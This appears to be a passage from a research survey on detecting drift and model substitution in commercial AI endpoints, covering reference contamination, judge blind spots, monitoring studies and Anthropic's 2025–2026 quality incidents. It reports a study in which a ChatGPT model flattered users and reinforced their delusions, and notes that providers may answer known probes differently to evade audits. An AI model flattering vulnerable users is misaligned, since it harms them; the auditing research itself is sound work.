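Leaked questions can unintentionally distort a comparison. Suppose a reference set includes 100 exam questions, and the trusted model was trained on web pages that contained the answers to 20 of them. It gets all 20 right and 60% of the others, so it scores 68%. Its successor has the same ability but was trained without those pages, so it scores 60%. The drift test correctly detects that the answers to these questions have changed, but the successor is no worse at answering new questions. If only the successor has seen the answers, the score rises by 8 points instead. If the successor has learned to repeat the old answers to a fifth of the questions, and every other answer changes, the average change shrinks by a fifth.

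A provider that does not cooperate is harder to test, because it may treat probes differently from other requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* evaluated ways to check which model such a provider is serving, and concluded that software-only methods are fundamentally unreliable. Statistical tests on text needed many queries and failed to detect subtle substitutions. Methods based on log probabilities failed because the values vary too much between identical requests on production systems. The paper instead recommends attestation by trusted hardware, for which it measured only a modest loss of speed.

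Log probabilities may be good evidence that an endpoint has changed over time but poor evidence of which model it is running. This would explain the apparent conflict between the finding about log probabilities and the success of log probability tracking. That method compares an endpoint with its own recent past, and its tests assumed an honest provider. Checking an endpoint against a separately run copy of the model is harder, because the two may use different hardware and software.

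Zhu and colleagues designed their rank test partly for uncooperative providers, and describe it as robust to providers that respond differently when they detect a test. But it had little power to detect 8-bit versions of a model, so it does not change the conclusion about subtle substitutions. When a provider has a strong reason to deceive, an unchanged result on probes it knows about is weak evidence that the model is unchanged.

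### A judge with a blind spot

Using the same judge before and after an update prevents a change of judge from looking like drift, but the judge can still make errors. A judge that misses some harmful answers shrinks every measured change, as Kaplan's classifier did, and one that also flags harmless answers shrinks it further. If the judge flags a proportion t of harmful answers and f of harmless ones, the measured change is the true change in the harmful share multiplied by t − f, which is zero when t equals f.

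The distortion can be much worse if the judge detects some kinds of harm better than others. For example, a judge might flag 95% of openly harmful answers, 5% of subtly harmful ones and no harmless ones. Before an update, 10% of answers are openly harmful and none are subtly harmful, so the measured rate is 9.5%. After the update, none are openly harmful but 20% are subtly harmful, so the measured rate falls to 1% even though the true rate has doubled.

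Jones-Farmer and colleagues recommend checking the measuring system before collecting a baseline, and it makes sense to check the judge first here too. People should read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, because any harmful answers it missed will be among them. If 5% of those answers are harmful, reading 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. A test on whole texts can also help, since it does not use the judge. In the example, the answers changed a great deal while their harm score fell, which is a good reason to read some of them.

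### How far the remedies go

The table shows which problems each of four common remedies can reveal.

| Remedy | Stray outputs | Fault already in the trusted model | Known probes | Judge's blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several dated references | If some dates are clean | If the fault is newer than the oldest reference | No | No |
| Unpublished probes | No | If they cover the fault and have an absolute standard | Yes, until they leak | No |
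| Null tests within the baseline | If the contamination varies between sessions | No | No | No |
| Independent sources | Yes | If the source does not share the fault | Sometimes | If it includes another judge or human readers |

Collecting reference samples on several dates helps because contamination is often temporary. If the April and June samples match but the May sample differs, something probably went wrong in May. If April and May match but June differs, the endpoint may have changed permanently, and the tester needs a July sample to find out. Splitting 900 reference answers evenly across three dates makes the standard error of each comparison with 300 new answers about 22% larger than if all 900 were used. If the three samples agree, the tester can pool them and recover the lost precision.

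Null tests within the baseline need no new data, but they can only detect uneven contamination. If the provider sent 20% of requests to the changed configuration throughout the collection period, every session would have the same mixture and the tests would have no difference to detect. Agreement within the baseline therefore shows that the endpoint was stable, but it doesn't show that the endpoint was serving the intended model.

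Keeping probes and their answers off the web makes them less likely to end up in training data, but the provider still receives every probe the tester sends. New questions with known correct answers are especially useful because the tester can score them against the answer key without first asking the trusted model. They let the tester avoid leaked questions and check for faults that were already in the reference.

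An independent source is the only one of the four that can help with every problem, provided it really is independent. A private copy of the published weights is unaffected by a provider's botched rollout, but it has every fault the developer trained into the model. Five providers serving those weights share the same faults, so their agreement doesn't show whether the answers are safe. Two judges built on the same model may also miss the same things. Outsiders have no second copy of a closed model to compare, so their independent evidence has to come from answer keys, human readers and judges built on other developers' models.

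## What monitoring of live services has found

Researchers monitoring a commercial endpoint see only its outputs. Unlike in a controlled experiment, they do not know whether or when the model changed, so they cannot check an alarm unless the provider discloses what it did. Providers have confirmed only a few of the changes that outsiders have reported.

### Endpoints that differ from the published weights

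In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the Hamming test to compare 31 endpoints, run by nine providers, with the published weights of four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints failed, meaning that at least half of ten repeated tests, each at α = 0.01, rejected both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the model. Sampling noise alone would almost never make an endpoint fail.

Perplexity failed the test on all four models, Amazon Bedrock on three of four, Groq on two of four, Fireworks on one of four and Replicate on one of two. Azure, DeepInfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed every test. The test may have missed other endpoints that differed from the published weights, because three of the eleven failing endpoints passed on Wikipedia passages and failed only on coding or chat prompts, and Gao and colleagues tested the larger 70B models only on Wikipedia passages.

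An endpoint can pass the test without serving the original weights. Together AI passed even though it was one of two providers that had disclosed an optimization that could alter outputs, in its case quantization. The test has little power against 8-bit versions of some Llama models, so it could have missed a quantized model. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, is a co-founder of Together AI, and states that no provider saw the research before publication.

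The failures are hard to interpret too. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's are. Its answers were also unusually alike, which could come from a lower sampling temperature as easily as from different weights. A formatting fault alone can cause a failure, as it did for the Mistral endpoint that dropped the first space of each answer. Gao and colleagues report no confirmation from the providers. Their audit doesn't show whether any endpoint had drifted, because it used the published weights as its reference.

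### Sudden changes in 2025 and early 2026

Chauvin and colleagues used log probability tracking to look for drift on 189 endpoints. They sent hourly requests for more than four months in 2025, but followed the average endpoint for only about 12 weeks. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, one endpoint-year means one endpoint followed for a year, or two followed for six months each.

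| Provider | Changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
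| All providers | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes, although about six would be expected at the average rate, which suggests that they were more stable than average. DeepSeek's single endpoint also showed none, but only about 0.1 would be expected, so its result is uninformative. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The published weights of these models do not change, but each host chooses its own software, hardware and precision, which can alter the model's behavior.

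The rule for flagging a change was much less sensitive than the method's results on TinyChange might suggest. The average log probability had to stand out from the endpoint's recent history and also move by more than 1, which means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. The 37 changes are therefore large, sudden jumps, but a large jump in this statistic need not matter to users. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens' names changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

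Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about the earlier changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the 37 changes has been confirmed.

The field test of B3IT, the border-input method, produced one clear confirmation. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days in early 2026, collecting three answers a day to each of up to five border inputs. Eight endpoints met their criterion for a change, which required the average distance from the reference answers to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more.

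One of the eight changes matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two other changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, affected DeepSeek-V3-0324. Together AI had redirected its users from that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, so the other two hosts may have done the same, but one company's changelog is weak evidence about the others. The remaining five changes are unexplained.

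Stability Monitor reports the only confirmation that came directly from a provider. Parasail said it had switched hardware suppliers. Leshin and colleagues, most of whom work for the organization that runs the monitor, compared companies that host the open-weight model Kimi K2. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes. At DeepInfra, nearly every new fingerprint triggered an alarm.

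DeepInfra may have spread requests over machines that gave slightly different outputs, so that each fingerprint sampled a different mixture. This is more plausible than DeepInfra changing its configuration every few hours, which is unlikely. If so, the endpoint was variable but not drifting, and a baseline made from a single fingerprint could not represent it. Moonshot's result is some evidence that the monitor doesn't raise constant alarms on a stable endpoint.

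### Why the counts cannot be compared

Dividing the number of changes by the time observed seems to put the studies on a common scale, but the resulting rates differ enormously.

| Monitoring | Comparison | What counts as a change | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Each day with the next | A large, sudden jump | 0.86 |
| B3IT | Each day with stored answers | A large shift lasting at least four days | 2.4 |
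| Stability Monitor at DeepInfra | Each fingerprint with the latest baseline | Enough accumulated evidence of any difference | About 2,000 |

The last figure assumes a fingerprint every four hours and an alarm each time. Even the B3IT figure depends on which days are included. A change counted only if there were four days of data on either side, so one could fall on only about 15 of the 23 days. Dividing by those days gives a rate of 3.7.

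The same event can also produce different counts under different methods. If a fault suddenly alters every answer and ends after two days, log probability tracking would record two changes, one at the start and one at the end, while B3IT's four-day rule would record none. If a provider routes requests at random between two kinds of machine, Stability Monitor might raise repeated alarms, but log probability tracking would probably record nothing because each day's mixture resembles the next.

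B3IT and Stability Monitor also differ in sensitivity. An update that breaks three of five two-way ties raises B3IT's average distance from 0.25 to only about 0.4, which is below the threshold. Stability Monitor could detect such an update by accumulating evidence over many fingerprints.

Log probability tracking and B3IT each work only on some endpoints, so neither study monitored a random sample of commercial services. The higher rate of changes found with B3IT therefore doesn't show that providers changed their models more often in 2026 than in 2025.

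### Tests of the same name months apart

Continuous monitoring can show when a model changed, but the cheap probes it uses reveal little about the effects of the change. Repeating a full behavioral study under the same model name shows more about those effects, though it gives a less precise date for the change.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. The paper compared its early October 2025 results for gpt-5-chat-latest with mid-August results for the same model name from the developer of the benchmark SpiralBench. In August, harmful behaviors such as flattery and reinforcing delusions were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. In October, the helpful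 behaviors were more common by a similar factor.

ChatGPT-4o served as a control in this comparison. It behaved about the same on both dates, which makes it less likely that a difference in the simulated user or the grading caused the reversal. The evidence is limited to 14 conversations per date, graded only by GPT-5, and no provider statement confirms it. The reversal is good evidence of drift at the endpoint, but OpenAI had not promised to keep the endpoint the same and, as Kaplan points out, could direct its name to an updated version.

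Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested a dated model name, which is supposed to be more stable than an undated one. On 14 September 2025 and again exactly a year later, Facchini asked gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 to act as an investor. On each date, the model decided 5,400 times whether to fund the same startup and how much to invest, while the founder's name and university varied. The two sets of prompts were identical to the byte.

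On both dates, the model invested more in founders who had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than in those from less prestigious universities. This advantage was about four fifths as large in the second year as in the first, and the overall pattern of bias was significantly different. The first year's results were therefore still correct about the direction of the bias, but no longer about its size at the endpoint.

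Facchini did not record which model name the endpoint returned in 2025, so identifying the first model depends on the saved collection code. Tests on two dates also cannot show when the shift happened or whether it came from new weights, filters or hardware. The finding does not contradict the 2025 log probability study, which found no changes at OpenAI, because that study ended months before Facchini's second test and its rule would not have flagged small or gradual shifts.

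Facchini could not repeat the test on the three other models from 2025 because Google had shut one down, Mistral had retired another, and Together AI had withdrawn the third from the service Facchini used. In their documents, the providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider gave less than it had promised.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

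When a provider has explained what went wrong in an incident, outsiders can work out whether a drift test would have found it. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. *Anthropic full postmortem* (Kellogg, 2025) lists them as requests sent to servers meant for very long inputs, corrupted output, and an error in how one type of chip selected the most likely tokens.

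According to Anthropic's status notice, which Willison quotes, the longest fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September. It affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and a larger percentage from 29 August. A second fault affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the root causes by 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began.

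Users noticed the drop in quality first. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, as quoted by Willison, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had not detected the drop and that its privacy controls had made the investigation harder. It also said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

The main difficulty for a drift test would have been that few requests were affected, at most 16% for Sonnet 4 according to Chauvin and colleagues. If the faulty servers always gave the same answer to a border input that normally splits evenly between two tokens, the split would move from 50–50 to 58–42 at the peak. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at α = 0.05, a tester would need about 600 answers from before the fault and another 600 from during it. At B3IT's maximum rate of 15 answers a day, collecting the second set would take 40 days, longer than the fault lasted.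 If only 1% of requests were affected, the tester would need about 157,000 answers from each period.

Log probability tracking would have missed the fault under its field rule, even if Claude's endpoints had returned log probabilities. Only 16% of requests were affected, so the faulty servers' log probabilities would have had to differ from normal by more than 6 on average to move the overall average by 1. Checking individual readings would work better, because about four of each day's 24 readings would come from the faulty servers and might stand out clearly.

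But this calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of reaching a faulty server. Kellogg notes that the routing was "sticky", so an affected session stayed affected. A tester who sent every probe in one session would probably have seen either no fault or a constant one. Twenty separate sessions at the peak would have had a 97% chance of including at least one affected session, if each was routed independently.

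Corrupted output may be easier to find if it contains errors that a working model practically never makes. The tester can then count those errors instead of comparing whole distributions. If 0.5% of answers contained such an error, a sample of 600 answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Monitoring can also miss short faults. Anthropic reported one that affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. A weekly test at a fixed time would have had about a one in three chance of falling within that period. A daily test would have fallen within it two or three times, but B3IT's four-day rule would have excluded the result.

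### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes in its programming tool, Claude Code, and two related products. The API, through which developers send requests directly to the model, was not affected. Tests run only on the API would have correctly found no drift there, but would have missed the changes behind the complaints.

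| Change | In effect | What a probe of Claude Code would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The default settings |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | A session resumed after more than an hour idle |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | A reference set from the same model |

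Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, and the company did not initially reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its evaluations. The last fix came on 20 April, almost seven weeks after the first change.

A drift test run through Claude Code could probably have detected the lower reasoning effort within days, for example by recording how long the model worked on each task. Anthropic had announced that change within the product, so the test would mainly have been useful for measuring its effect. Any test that started a fresh session for each probe, which is the usual way to keep answers independent, would have missed the reasoning bug. Anthropic's code reviews and automated tests also missed it, and the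 company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic instructed the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Comparing answer lengths would have revealed the change quickly, but would not have shown that the model's code had become worse. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. Later, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means the success rate fell from 70% to 67%, a test using separate samples would need about 3,800 tasks from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

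Even that many tasks would not have been enough to detect the instruction's effect on Opus 4.7. Anthropic released the model in Claude Code on the same day as the instruction, so no user could have collected a reference set from the model without the instruction. Users could have detected drift in Opus 4.6, but to see the effect on Opus 4.7 they would have had to wait until Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.
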